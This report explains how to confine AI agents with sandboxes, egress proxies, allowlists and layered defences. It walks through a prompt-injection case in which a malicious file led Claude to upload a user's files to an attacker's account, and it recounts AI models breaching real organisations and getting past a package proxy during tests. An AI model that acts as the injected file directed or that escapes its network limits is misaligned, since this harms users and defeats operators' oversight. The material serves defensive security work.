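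Long allowlists make the problem worse. GitLab's flows have an optional setting, off by default, that adds more than 100 recommended domains to the allowlist, including code hosts, package registries and general cloud storage. GitLab warns that these domains could be used to take data out. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes a stricter approach in *Sandbox network isolation*. Under the isolation setting in Hawk, its evaluation platform, operators must name every host exactly and cannot use wildcards.

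Hawk also removes one of the most common entries from the list, the model API. A trusted program outside the agent's environment makes all the calls to the API, so the environment does not need to contact it. If the company in the running example did this, its virtual machine would need two outside services instead of three, and the company would not need rules about how the agent may use the model API.

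### The Cowork disclosure

In Anthropic's Cowork, the model API was the allowlist entry that caused trouble, because the allowlist checked where a request was going but not whose account it used. The user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine, and the user's files inside it came from a workspace folder the user had chosen.

An outside party reported that a malicious file in that folder could lead Claude to send the user's other files in the folder to an attacker's Anthropic account.

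Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly", but later in the same account describes its custom allowlist proxy as the piece that failed. Both descriptions make sense, because the virtual machine limited the exposure to files in the workspace, but the proxy let those files out. According to Anthropic, the model's own defences could not help either, because nothing looked anomalous.

The disclosure led Anthropic to treat each allowlist entry as a grant of capability, rather than treating the list as a filter on destinations. The capabilities granted by the entry for its API included uploading files to any Anthropic account. The company in the running example should therefore list what someone with their own account can do on its code host, as well as what its agent is supposed to do there.

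Anthropic's fix, the second proxy, checks for the virtual machine's own session token and rejects requests that use anyone else's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere, which partly limits what a request can reach through the API.

simedw's credential injection might have prevented the same harm in a different way. That proxy overwrites the credentials on outgoing requests with the operator's own, so an upload meant for a stranger's account should end up in the operator's account. Rejecting the request has the advantage of making the attempt obvious, while overwriting it may leave a log entry that looks normal.

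Neither method limits what the agent can do within the right account, so the proxy still needs narrow rules, for example about which repositories the agent can write to and who can read them.

### Inside or outside the virtual machine

Anthropic put the new proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot identify where a request came from. Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement to reliably identify the source of every request therefore conflicts here with the need to keep the proxy away from the agent.

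If the agent, or an attacker directing it, gained full control of the virtual machine, it could switch off a check that runs there. Users would then rely on whatever Anthropic enforces outside the machine. The repair is still a large improvement, because misusing the API used to require only a request to an approved address and now also requires control of the virtual machine or a flaw in the new proxy. Anthropic has also moved the agent loop, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, out of the machine. It did this for reliability, because any failure in the virtual machine used to make the whole product unusable. The code that Claude runs stays inside, where the machine's file and network controls still apply to it.

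Anthropic compares the virtual machine only with its own servers, but the user's computer is a third possible place for the check.

| Where the check runs | What it can establish about a request's source | What an attacker must control to disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the virtual machine | The session, and possibly the program that sent it | The virtual machine |
| On the host, outside the virtual machine | The virtual machine that sent it | The host |
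| At the receiving service | Only what the request and its connection reveal | The service |

simedw's system works from the host. Each sandbox has its own network connection to the proxy, which listens at a different address for each one, so the proxy can match a request to a sandbox without having to trust anything the sandbox reports. For a claim like Cowork's, that seems to be enough, because the important question is which session the request belongs to. Tran and colleagues also favour control from outside the agent's boundary. They reason that an agent cannot reliably block its own leaks, since the enforcer and the thing it is supposed to constrain would be the same.

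Decrypting the virtual machine's traffic has practical drawbacks in a desktop product. The software that does it would have to run on the host, where a flaw could expose the user's whole computer rather than one folder. Anthropic would also have to maintain that software for both macOS and Windows.

Controls inside the sandbox can be more fine-grained. NVIDIA describes a proxy in its OpenShell product that runs inside the sandbox and has separate rules for each program. In the running example, the company could let the version-control program contact the code host but refuse the same connection from a script the agent had just written. NVIDIA says the agent's process cannot modify or disable the proxy, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it depends on the operating system isolating the proxy from the agent. Per-program rules are also a weak check on intent, because the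 agent can run the approved program itself.

For the strongest claims, a sensible arrangement is to have a check on the host identify the session and to add program-level rules inside the sandbox. If someone defeats those rules, the host check still ties each request to the right account.

### A missing boundary

People can examine a badly designed boundary, but sometimes there is no boundary, and the agent keeps working as usual.

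If the sandbox software was missing, or the job lacked the permissions to create a sandbox, GitLab's flows ran without one and a warning appeared in the job's log. The job could then contact anything the machine running it could reach, and network rules set by an administrator had no effect. GitLab chose this behaviour so that flows would continue to work, and it still applies unless an administrator or group owner requires the sandbox.

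The warning used to be easy to misread. In the older copy of the page, it ended with "running command directly", and GitLab has since added "without sandbox". Even with the clearer wording, people only see the warning if they open the log of a job that appears to have succeeded. The WebSocket fault in June was much easier to notice because the flows stopped working.

GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists sandboxing among the controls that break up the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. A flow that falls back to running without a sandbox therefore lacks one of those controls.

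GitLab now has an option that makes the job fail if the sandbox cannot start, and projects cannot turn it off. GitLab documents that the option only checks that a command with the right name is present, so a project that supplies its own software image or setup script controls what that command does. GitLab's *Security considerations* notes that the setup script's commands come from a configuration file in the repository. An agent that can edit the repository could propose a change to that file, so reviewers should treat it as part of the barrier. GitLab also recommends a firewall outside the job, which would limit network access whether or not the sandbox started.

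Claude Code also had flaws at start-up. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people outside Anthropic reported three flaws in which it processed material from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder, which could let code from a malicious project run without consent. The permission prompt worked, but it appeared too late to mediate everything. Anthropic changed the order, so Claude Code now waits for the user's agreement before it reads or acts on the project's settings.

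Misconfigured test environments have had more serious results. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, some of them dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI describes a related problem in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, where agents had open internet access but no explicit instructions on how they could use it. One of OpenAI's models took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. The institute said the missing instructions may have contributed. Clearer instructions might well have helped, but they would not have limited what the agents could reach.

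An operator can test for a missing boundary before each run. A script inside the sandbox tries to contact a harmless address that the rules forbid, and the job starts only if the attempt fails. This tests the boundary more directly than checking that the sandbox software is installed. The script must also try name lookups and other protocols, because a test of web requests alone would have passed in OpenAI's environment on 20 September.

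## How far to trust young or unaudited enforcement code

A test like that can show that traffic has no other way out, but not that the proxy makes the right decision about the traffic it receives. That depends on the enforcement code, the software that carries out the policy, including its parsers, configuration loader and key handling. Anderson's third requirement was that people must be able to analyse such code completely. Most companies couldn't do that for a proxy that decrypts web traffic, so they look for indirect evidence, and the code's age is the easiest to find.

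Most operators should not use a young inspection proxy as their sole barrier. New code tends to contain more undiscovered flaws than code that people have used for years, though its age matters less than how hard anyone has looked for flaws. A flaw in an inspection proxy is also unusually damaging, because the proxy parses input that an attacker may have written and often holds keys.

### Code age and undiscovered flaws

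Researchers can't count undiscovered flaws, so they study the ones that people eventually report. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined 140 security flaws reported over seven and a half years and fifteen releases of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. The study searched the source history for the release that introduced each flaw. It found that 87 of them (62%) were already in the code when the study period began. That original code still made up at least 61% of the system at the end, so it did not have a disproportionate share of the flaws.

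Reports of flaws in the original code fell slowly, from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The median flaw in that code went unreported for at least 2.6 years, and a statistical model fitted to the reports suggested that about a third of the original flaws were still undiscovered at the end of the period.

The original code had 8.6 reported flaws per million lines, while the code added in later releases had anywhere from none to 33. The release with the highest figure introduced two pieces of security software, one of them OpenSSL, a widely used library for TLS connections. Ozment and Schechter suggest that security code may contain more flaws, or that it may attract more people looking for them. An inspection proxy is also security code, so an operator should expect it to have more flaws, attract more scrutiny, or both.

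Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had questioned whether software improves in this way. He argued that the available data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. The rate fell in only one of the four operating systems he examined, and other factors might have explained the fall. Ozment and Schechter replied that his database did not reliably record when each flaw had entered the code. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD work to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They concluded that both had become more secure, although today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

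OpenBSD and Firefox are poor stand-ins for an obscure proxy because so many people look for flaws in them. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reports no consistent rise or fall in security bugs across a large set of projects, though individual projects had strong upward or downward trends. Code seems to get safer with age when people keep looking for flaws and fixing them, and there is little reason to expect that otherwise.

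In the largest of these studies, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues estimated that flaws in eleven open-source projects survived about four years on average. Project averages ranged from two years in Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome, to almost nine in tcpdump, a tool that records network traffic, with OpenSSL at about seven. The researchers linked 5,914 publicly catalogued flaws to the changes that fixed them, then used each project's history to estimate when the faulty code had arrived. On 1,171 flaws with known starting dates, this method overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, so only the averages are reliable.

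Google (2024) used those lifetimes for its much-quoted calculation that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The calculation assumes that a constant fraction of the remaining flaws disappears each year. If the average lifetime is λ years, the density of flaws after t years is the starting density multiplied by e^(−t/λ). The factor of 3.4 comes from a λ of about 4.1 years, taken from the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, and the factor of 7.4 comes from a λ of 2.5 years, which is typical of Google's own projects.

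The formula relies on recorded flaw lifetimes, which exclude flaws that nobody has found. Ozment and Schechter also found that exponential models of this kind did not fit the OpenBSD data. But Google directly observed the general pattern in 2021, when it found that the density of memory-safety flaws in Android fell as the code got older. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerable code was on average younger than the code around it, and that in some projects, such as Chromium, the gap was growing. They interpret this as a sign that the oldest parts are maturing. Another explanation is that nobody searches those parts, but they doubt that flaw-hunters treat old and very old code so differently.

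### Why a clean record can mislead

A lack of reported flaws is weak evidence that a new proxy is secure, even though it looks better than the record of any mature project. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) explains why. For 700 releases of 38 popular software packages, it compares the time from release to the first publicly reported exploitable flaw with the time from that flaw to the next one.

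Ordinary bugs turn up fastest just after a release, but security flaws often don't. In 62% of releases, the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and second, and the median initial wait was 110 days. If flaws turned up at a steady rate, the first wait would be longer in about half of releases, so the effect is moderate. Clark and colleagues call this initial quiet period a honeymoon and attribute it mainly to attackers needing time to learn the software.

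The first flaw reported in each release ended its quiet period, and 77% of these flaws also affected earlier versions, where no one had reported them.

A clean record is weak evidence of security when few people are looking for flaws. Suppose a proxy contains 20 serious flaws, each with a 2% chance of being discovered within a year. If discoveries are independent, the chance of a year without a single report is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If a more thorough search gave each flaw a 50% chance of discovery, all 20 would escape notice only about once in a million times, so a clean result would be strong evidence against there being that many flaws.

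How far to trust enforcement code depends on how much searching for flaws it has withstood. Two years of use inside one company may include almost no such searching, since the company's agents mostly send ordinary requests and its engineers have other work to do.

Clark and colleagues conclude that reusing established components gives attackers a head start, because they already know the code. In the data, reuse shortened the quiet period, but the flaws were there however long it lasted. An operator who writes an unfamiliar proxy to gain time is betting that nobody will study it, and an agent sending requests through it all day has plenty of opportunity to do so.

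### Parsers and keys in an inspection proxy

The claim that a proxy flaw does unusual damage is easier to defend. In the running example, the proxy interprets TLS handshakes, web requests and rules about those requests. The requests come from an untrusted agent, and the responses may come from a server that an attacker controls. The proxy also holds the key that signs substitute certificates and can use the company's code-host token and model API key. If a flaw let an attacker take control of the proxy, it could expose secrets that were never inside the virtual machine. The firewall has a much simpler job and holds no secrets.

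Interception also means that a program in the sandbox can no longer verify the code host's certificate itself. It can verify only its connection to the proxy and has to rely on the proxy to check the real server, according to *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. If the proxy accepts certificates that it should reject, it could attach the company's real token to a request and send both to an impostor. Credential injection therefore protects the token only if the proxy checks certificates properly.

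Commercial products have a poor record here. Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, detected interception from the distinct way each browser opens TLS connections. If a request is labelled as coming from Firefox but the connection does not look like one of Firefox's, a product in between has probably intercepted it. They tested nearly eight billion connections to Firefox's update servers, a group of shopping sites and Cloudflare's network, and 4% to 11% showed signs of interception, depending on the service.

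Interception made these connections less secure than they would have been with the browser alone in 97% of cases at Firefox's servers, 54% at Cloudflare and 32% at the shopping sites. It modestly improved security for some outdated browsers. Among connections through network appliances, 58% had severe weaknesses that could let someone else intercept the traffic later.

The researchers also tested products directly in early 2016. Eleven of the twelve corporate appliances exposed connections to known attacks in their default settings, and five introduced severe vulnerabilities, such as failing to validate certificates correctly. Some manufacturers made serious mistakes when modifying TLS libraries or writing their own implementation of the protocol. Others shipped libraries that were years out of date.

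The appliances came from well-known manufacturers, so these results provide little evidence about the risks of young code. They suggest that interception is hard to do well, even for companies that sell it. The outdated libraries are also a warning about old code in general, since a product that never received a fix still has the flaw, even if someone fixed it years ago.

Newer measurements do not settle how good today's agent proxies are. *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (2018) developed a test framework for appliances, including a comprehensive set of certificate checks, on the grounds that earlier work had tested them only superficially. *Okara* (2026) analysed 37,349 Android apps and found that 8,374, about 22%, were open to interception because of TLS vulnerabilities. These apps are clients rather than proxies, but a proxy acts as a client whenever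 it connects to a real server. Developers evidently still get the client side of TLS wrong quite often, so operators should test their own proxies instead of assuming that the problems of 2016 have been fixed.

### Anthropic's custom components

The most relevant evidence about agents comes from Anthropic. The virtual machine software, seccomp and gVisor it used proved dependable, but its own allowlist proxy failed in the case described in the Cowork disclosure. Anthropic concludes that the weakest layer is usually the one a company built itself, and tells other developers to be wary of custom components.

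This is one company's account of three products, with no figures for how much code or testing each component had. More flaws may also have turned up in the newer parts because Anthropic's reviewers concentrated on them. They did so because well-resourced attackers had already tested gVisor and seccomp for years. But an outside party found the Cowork flaw, so the company's own search cannot explain the whole pattern.

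The proxy had a harder job than the virtual machine, which never has to decide whether an upload is legitimate. The fault was in Cowork's rule, not in the proxy's code, so a twenty-year-old proxy with the same rule would have let the same files out.

A company that buys an established proxy usually still has to write its own rules, so the lesson for custom components still applies. Thousands of organisations may have tested the proxy's parser, but nobody else has tested the company's combination of rules, services and credentials.

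Anthropic's repair shows how hard the advice is to follow, because the second proxy is itself a new custom component. That was probably unavoidable, as no standard isolation primitive can identify which Anthropic account a request will use. But Anthropic gave the new proxy a narrow task, which makes it easier to test.

### Old flaws and automated search

Flaws can also survive for years in long-used software. Alexopoulos and colleagues looked at the five longest-lived flaws among those with known starting dates. Four were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on which many sandboxes depend, and each had been there for about 13 years. Two of those four were found with syzkaller, a tool that automatically sends the kernel large numbers of unusual system calls.

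Such discoveries show that serious flaws can survive years of use, even in some of the most closely studied code in the world. Better search methods can also suddenly make old code look much worse. People had already tested the same area of the kernel with similar tools, yet new techniques kept finding more flaws.

AI systems may do the same on a larger scale. In the July 2026 OpenAI incident, agents got past a package proxy through a previously unknown flaw. In April, Anthropic had judged its Claude Mythos Preview model too dangerous to release, but it expects wider release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as defenders harden critical systems. Defenders have reason to prepare for AI systems that can read unfamiliar code quickly and search it persistently for flaws.

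This makes age weaker evidence of security, because a long record mainly shows what human attackers and older tools failed to find. If a model can find flaws that they missed, ten years without a known breach before the model existed give less assurance against an attacker who uses it. Operators should not cite the age of a kernel or hypervisor as proof that it cannot fail.

There is still reason to trust an old proxy more than a new one, because the old one has survived earlier searches for vulnerabilities and the new one may not have survived any. Automated search could even hurt young code more than old code. If vulnerabilities in new software go unfound for a while because attackers need time to learn it, a model that learns it in an afternoon would shorten that period.

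Defenders can use the same tools, and young projects may gain the most. A small team that could never have attracted years of outside review could have a capable model search every version of its proxy for flaws before release. A record of what the search covered and what the team fixed would be better evidence than the release date. The search would still be a test, with the limits that Anderson described, so the team should repeat it when better models become available.

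### What an audit establishes

In an audit, specialists examine a particular piece of software for a limited time, by reading the code, testing it or both, and report the flaws they find. "Audited" on a product page could refer to three months of work on the whole system or three days on its login screen, so an operator has to read the report to find out what was examined.

An audit's scope matters most. An audit of the proxy's web dashboard doesn't cover its parser, and an audit of the parser may not cover the TLS library underneath. The audit report should also explain what kind of attacker the auditors assumed. Many proxies were designed for employees who have no particular wish to defeat them. An auditor who assumed such users might have ignored hostile code in the sandbox that sends requests designed to confuse the proxy, which is the most important threat here.

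The report should also identify the exact version, because software keeps changing. In OpenBSD's case, an audit of the first version in the study would have covered at least 61% of the lines in the version released seven years later. The real overlap was probably larger, because the researchers' method counted even trivial edits as changes. But new code can change how old lines behave, for example by sending them input they never had to handle before. The date matters because auditors could not have looked for kinds of flaw that were discovered after the audit.

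The operator needs to know whether the developers fixed the flaws an audit found and whether the auditors checked the fixes. If both happened, a long list of serious flaws can be a good sign. An audit with no findings is harder to interpret, because either the code is good or the auditors did not look hard enough.

An extensive audit can still miss many flaws. OpenBSD's developers carried out an extensive security audit shortly before the study period began and repaired numerous flaws without announcing them. Outsiders and developers still reported 87 flaws in that code over the next seven and a half years, though the audit may well have prevented many more.

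### What other assurance adds

Publishing source code helps uncover flaws only if outsiders look for them. In the data from Clark and colleagues, the median quiet period was 115 days for open-source releases and 98 for closed ones, so publishing the code did not make flaws surface faster. Anthropic published the sandbox software behind Claude Code so that others could audit the boundary. Franceschi's similar reason for publishing CrabTrap is that other teams will run into unusual cases that Brex's own agents never produce. This is a sensible way to improve a young proxy, but it means early users do some of the testing.

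The choice of programming language can remove a whole class of flaw. In languages such as C and C++, a programming mistake can let a program read or write memory it should not touch, and attackers can often use this to take control of the program. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most such mistakes automatically. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw, before release, in about 5 million lines of Rust in Android. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code.

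These are Google's own estimates, and the Rust figure is based on a single flaw in relatively young code that may contain others not yet found. But the code's age alone is unlikely to explain a difference of more than a thousandfold. Rust should help especially with parsers that handle hostile data, and the Chromium project has already replaced its parsers for several file formats with Rust versions.

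Memory safety does not prevent other kinds of flaws, which by 2025 made up more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities. A proxy written in Rust can still accept a bad certificate or enforce a rule that permits too much. Rust also lets programmers suspend some of its checks, and they do so in about 4% of Android's Rust code.

Small size makes other kinds of assurance easier. An outside reviewer can read 3,000 lines closely but can only sample 300,000. Size alone does not predict the number of flaws very well. Ozment and Schechter found no statistically significant link between how much code a release changed and how many flaws it introduced, although they compared only eight releases. A short program that leaves the difficult work to a large library is not really small, because the library is part of the enforcement code.

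Fuzzing, which is automated testing with huge numbers of unusual or malformed inputs, is particularly good at finding inputs that crash a parser. The fuzzer Syzkaller alone has led to fixes for more than 3,000 bugs in the Linux kernel. But Alexopoulos and colleagues saw no clear effect on how long the kernel's memory-related vulnerabilities survived, perhaps because new tools kept finding old flaws or because many bugs found by fuzzing never enter the public catalogue. They warn that "already fuzzed" can be a misleading label, and Google notes that people have found vulnerabilities in extensively fuzzed code. A proxy also doesn't crash when it wrongly permits an upload, so a fuzzer will detect the error only if someone has also written a check for forbidden requests that get through.

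Formal verification comes closest to what Anderson wanted. Engineers write a precise specification and prove mathematically, usually with a computer checking the proof, that the code meets it for every possible input. The work is demanding, so it is much better suited to a small function that decides whether a request matches a rule than to a complete proxy with decryption and logging. A proof also shows only that the code meets its specification, so it would not have caught Cowork's fault if the specification had contained the same rule.

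### A checklist for the running example

Suppose the company built its proxy on an established open-source one and added 3,000 lines of its own code for the rules and credential injection. The system has run for four months without a reported flaw. The company should examine the open-source and custom code separately, because the open-source code has been in use longer.

| Evidence to look for | Established proxy and TLS library | The company's 3,000 lines |
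|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny | Years of outside use; check how the maintainers handle reported flaws | Four months with one user; the clean record means little |
| Audit | Compare the audited parts and version with the installed ones, and check that the maintainers fixed the findings | None so far; an outside reviewer could read all of it |
| Certificate checks | Connect to test servers with expired, self-signed and wrongly named certificates; the proxy should refuse them all | Confirm that no added code or setting switches these checks off |
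| Malformed input | Check that the maintainers fuzz the parsers regularly | Fuzz the code that reads requests and rules |
| Memory safety | Find out which parsers use C or C++ | Use a memory-safe language |
| Rules that match the claim | Outside the maintainers' control | List what a stranger's account could do at each allowed service, then test that the proxy refuses it |
| Exposure of secrets | Identify which part holds the signing key | Give the code-host token the fewest rights that the job allows, and practise revoking it |
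| Updates | Name someone to follow security notices and install fixes promptly | Repeat the tests after each change, and the review after significant ones |

Most of the gaps are in the right-hand column, and these are also the easiest to close. The company could pay for an outside review of its own code and write tests for every rule within a few weeks. It cannot realistically do the same for the TLS library, so it has to rely on other people's scrutiny and install their fixes quickly.

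Some rows matter more than others. The company might accept a delay in fuzzing its rule loader if only trusted staff can edit the rules. If the proxy fails a certificate test, the company should switch off credential injection until someone fixes the problem, because the next request could send the real code-host token to an impostor.

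## When a second layer reduces the risk

Testing and review can improve a proxy, but they cannot rule out a serious flaw, so engineers usually put other controls around it, an approach called defence in depth. NIST's (2022) guide to engineering trustworthy systems defines it as preventing or minimising loss by "employing multiple coordinated mechanisms". Under this approach, designers should place several barriers along the sequence of events that leads to a loss, avoid relying on any single one, and vary the type of barrier from one to the next, using organisational measures as well as technical ones. The guide connects this to the single failure criterion, a rule from safety engineering that an unacceptable loss should happen only after several independent malfunctions.

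Defence in depth began as a military tactic. EBSCO's *Defense in depth (computing)* describes the computing version as layers that slow an attack so that defenders have time to detect it and respond. Saltzer and Schroeder did not include it among the eight design principles they published in 1975, but *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most prominent of the few principles that emerged later.

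Official definitions of defence in depth still differ on its purpose. Oman's, one of several that Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth* collects, is about guarding against the failure of a single component and doesn't mention delay. The difference matters for egress because a file can leave in a single request. A layer that would refuse that request protects the file even if nobody is watching, while one that only slows the agent down depends on somebody reacting in time.

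### Layers that back each other up, and layers that don't

Suppose the company in the running example wants to be sure the agent cannot change its other repositories. A proxy rule permits changes only to the repository the agent is working on. The company could also issue a code-host token that is valid only for that repository. If the proxy wrongly passes a request to change another repository, the code host rejects it. If someone issues a token with too many rights, the proxy still blocks the request. The agent can change another repository only if both controls fail. OpenAI claimed this kind of redundancy for its repaired lookup filtering, saying that either of two layers would have prevented the access.

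The firewall only forces traffic through the proxy, so a failure of either one is enough to let data out. If the proxy wrongly approves an upload, the firewall doesn't stop it, and if the firewall fails, the agent can bypass the proxy.

NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Prevent an AI Assistant From Making* (2026) says that NemoClaw, its system for restricting AI assistants, has "two independent layers" against unauthorised connections. One is an egress policy that a gateway applies to every outbound connection request, and the other is a container whose only network path leads to that gateway. NVIDIA concludes that an unauthorised connection can succeed only if both layers fail.

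That conclusion is wrong for the failures that matter most. The container forces the agent's connections through the gateway, but it does not stop what the gateway wrongly permits. A flaw in the gateway's code, or a rule broader than the operator intended, lets the connection out along the approved path while the container remains intact. NVIDIA's statement holds if the gateway crashes, because the container leaves the agent no other way out.

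The isolation is still essential, but for this outcome an operator should count the two components as one barrier. NIST notes more generally that an element that depends on another for protection is exposed to any loss of that protection.

The same equipment can provide redundancy against one threat but not another. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) discusses the internet's thirteen root name servers, which are at the top of the system that translates names into addresses. A fire at one site leaves the other twelve servers running. But if an attacker could break into one server and use it to corrupt the whole set, each additional server would give the attacker another way in.

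Some layers don't protect against any of the same attacks. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent system into seven layers and claims to prove that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Many attacks cross layers, however. For example, a malicious file may mislead the model into sending a request that the proxy can refuse, even though the proxy never inspected the file. Still, the claim is a useful warning against judging protection by the number of controls. An operator should check which controls would stop each forbidden outcome.

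### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose an attack succeeds only if two layers both fail, and each layer fails with probability 0.01 when attacked. If the failures are independent, both layers fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. People who say that a second layer makes a system a hundred times safer have this calculation in mind.

A common-cause failure, meaning one fault or event that defeats several layers at once, spoils the calculation. Reliability engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model. This model assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures comes from causes that defeat both layers, and that the rest are independent. If each layer fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is approximately

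βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each layer has a 0.01 probability of failing and 10% of failures have a common cause, the probability that both layers fail is 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00108, about eleven times the probability for independent layers.

| Arrangement | Probability that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| One layer | 0.01 |
| Two layers, where either failure is enough | 0.0199 |
| Two independent layers, where both must fail | 0.0001 |
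| The same two layers with 10% common-cause failures | 0.00108 |
| The same two layers with 5% common-cause failures | 0.00059 |
| Three layers with 10% common-cause failures that defeat all three | 0.00100 |

These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real product, but they show where extra effort helps most. With 10% common-cause failures, two layers are still about nine times better than one, but common causes account for more than 90% of the remaining risk. Adding a third layer that is open to the same causes reduces the remaining risk by only about 7%. Halving the share of common causes reduces it by about 45%, without adding a layer.

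The second row of the table describes NemoClaw's arrangement if a failure in either part can let traffic out. The risk would then be 0.0199, about 200 times the risk with two independent layers that must both fail before traffic gets out.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Having separate teams write each layer might help avoid shared faults. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers were already using pairs of such programs in aircraft and railway signalling, and they usually assumed independent failures when calculating reliability.

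Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar signals whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification, which earlier use had cleared of many ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

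Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases, according to a calculation from the study's statistics. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. In one example, several programmers checking whether three points lay on a straight line allowed for only one of the two possible angles, zero and 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought that such common faults arose because some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working independently make the same mistakes there. They did not blame the specification.

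Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of inaccuracy. The original paper was fairly cautious. It covered one small problem and said the result showed only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts, not that they are useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, which Knight and Leveson had considered sound.

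Redundancy still reduced failures. The average program failed 387 times, whereas groups of three programs that decided by majority vote failed 131 times on average, and 68% of the groups never failed. But a rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that the average group would have failed less than once if the programs had failed independently.

A virtual machine and an inspection proxy do such different jobs that their failures are probably less correlated than those of the programs in the experiment. But a company that asks a coding agent to write a second proxy from the same list of rules nearly repeats that experiment. It should expect some improvement, but much less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest.

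Testing cannot easily show how much a second layer reduces the risk, because the failures that matter are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require. Sandbox operators may not need rates that low, but to claim a joint failure rate of 0.0001, they need more evidence than two separate rates of 0.01.

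### Choosing layers with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Strigini show how correlation arises even when two layers run on separate machines and never affect each other. They take two intrusion detectors as their example. Some attacks are harder to recognise than others, so each detector's chance of missing an attack depends on the attack. The probability that both miss the next one is

Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

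Q_A and Q_B are the detectors' average miss rates, and the functions θ_A and θ_B give each detector's chance of missing a particular attack. The covariance measures how much the detectors tend to miss the same attacks. It is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the same attacks are hard for both, and negative if each detector tends to catch what the other misses.

Suppose half of all theft attempts involve source code and half involve customer records. The proxy has two filters. Each misses 10% of attempts overall, and their misses are independent within each kind of theft.

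| How the filters miss | Both miss, with an even mix | Both miss, if every attempt involves source code |
|---|---|---|
| Each misses 10% of both kinds | 1% | 1% |
| Both miss 20% of source code and no customer records | 2% | 4% |
| One misses 20% of source code only; the other misses 20% of customer records only | 0% | 0% |

The filters' average scores are the same in all three rows, so an operator who chose by those scores could easily pick the pair in the middle row. Attackers can also double their chances against that pair by concentrating on source code. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors separately on each category of attack.

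They describe three ways to make the layers diverse. In separation, designers isolate the layers from shared causes of failure, for example by using different machines or development teams. In forced diversity, they deliberately build the layers by different methods. In tailored diversity, they choose each layer to be strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. Tailored diversity is the most promising for agents, because engineers often know what a particular control cannot do.

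Zhang and colleagues propose a design in which one component learns how much of a user's personal data to give a temporary agent, while a firewall with fixed rules enforces hard limits in case that component makes a mistake. The firewall does not learn, so bad training cannot loosen its limits. Similarly, the narrow token in the running example restricts the agent to one repository even if the proxy misreads the request.

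### What layers commonly share

Two components can have different names and different manufacturers and still fail together. The table lists five things that an operator should check.

| What the layers share | How one fault can defeat both | A remedy in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Anyone who controls the company's server can change both the firewall and the proxy | Enforce an additional network limit on separate equipment |
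| Credentials | One stolen management key opens both sets of controls | Use different accounts and keys for each |
| Policy file | One mistaken entry permits the same request at both layers | Set the token's rights separately at the code host |
| Parser | Two proxies built on the same library misread the same request | Make the second control one that does not depend on reading the request |
| Administrator | One person's misunderstanding ends up in both sets of rules | Have a second person write or approve one of them |

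Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine, but four of them rely on the kernel inside it. An agent that gained full control of that kernel would face only the other two.

A shared policy file is especially easy to overlook because both layers may be working as designed. If Anthropic had added another company's proxy behind Cowork's original one and given it the same allowlist, both would have let the files through.

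Layers can also rely on the same evidence. In the Cowork disclosure and the February phishing exercise, the model's own defences had nothing unusual to detect. A second model that checked whether the resulting requests looked normal might well have approved them too.

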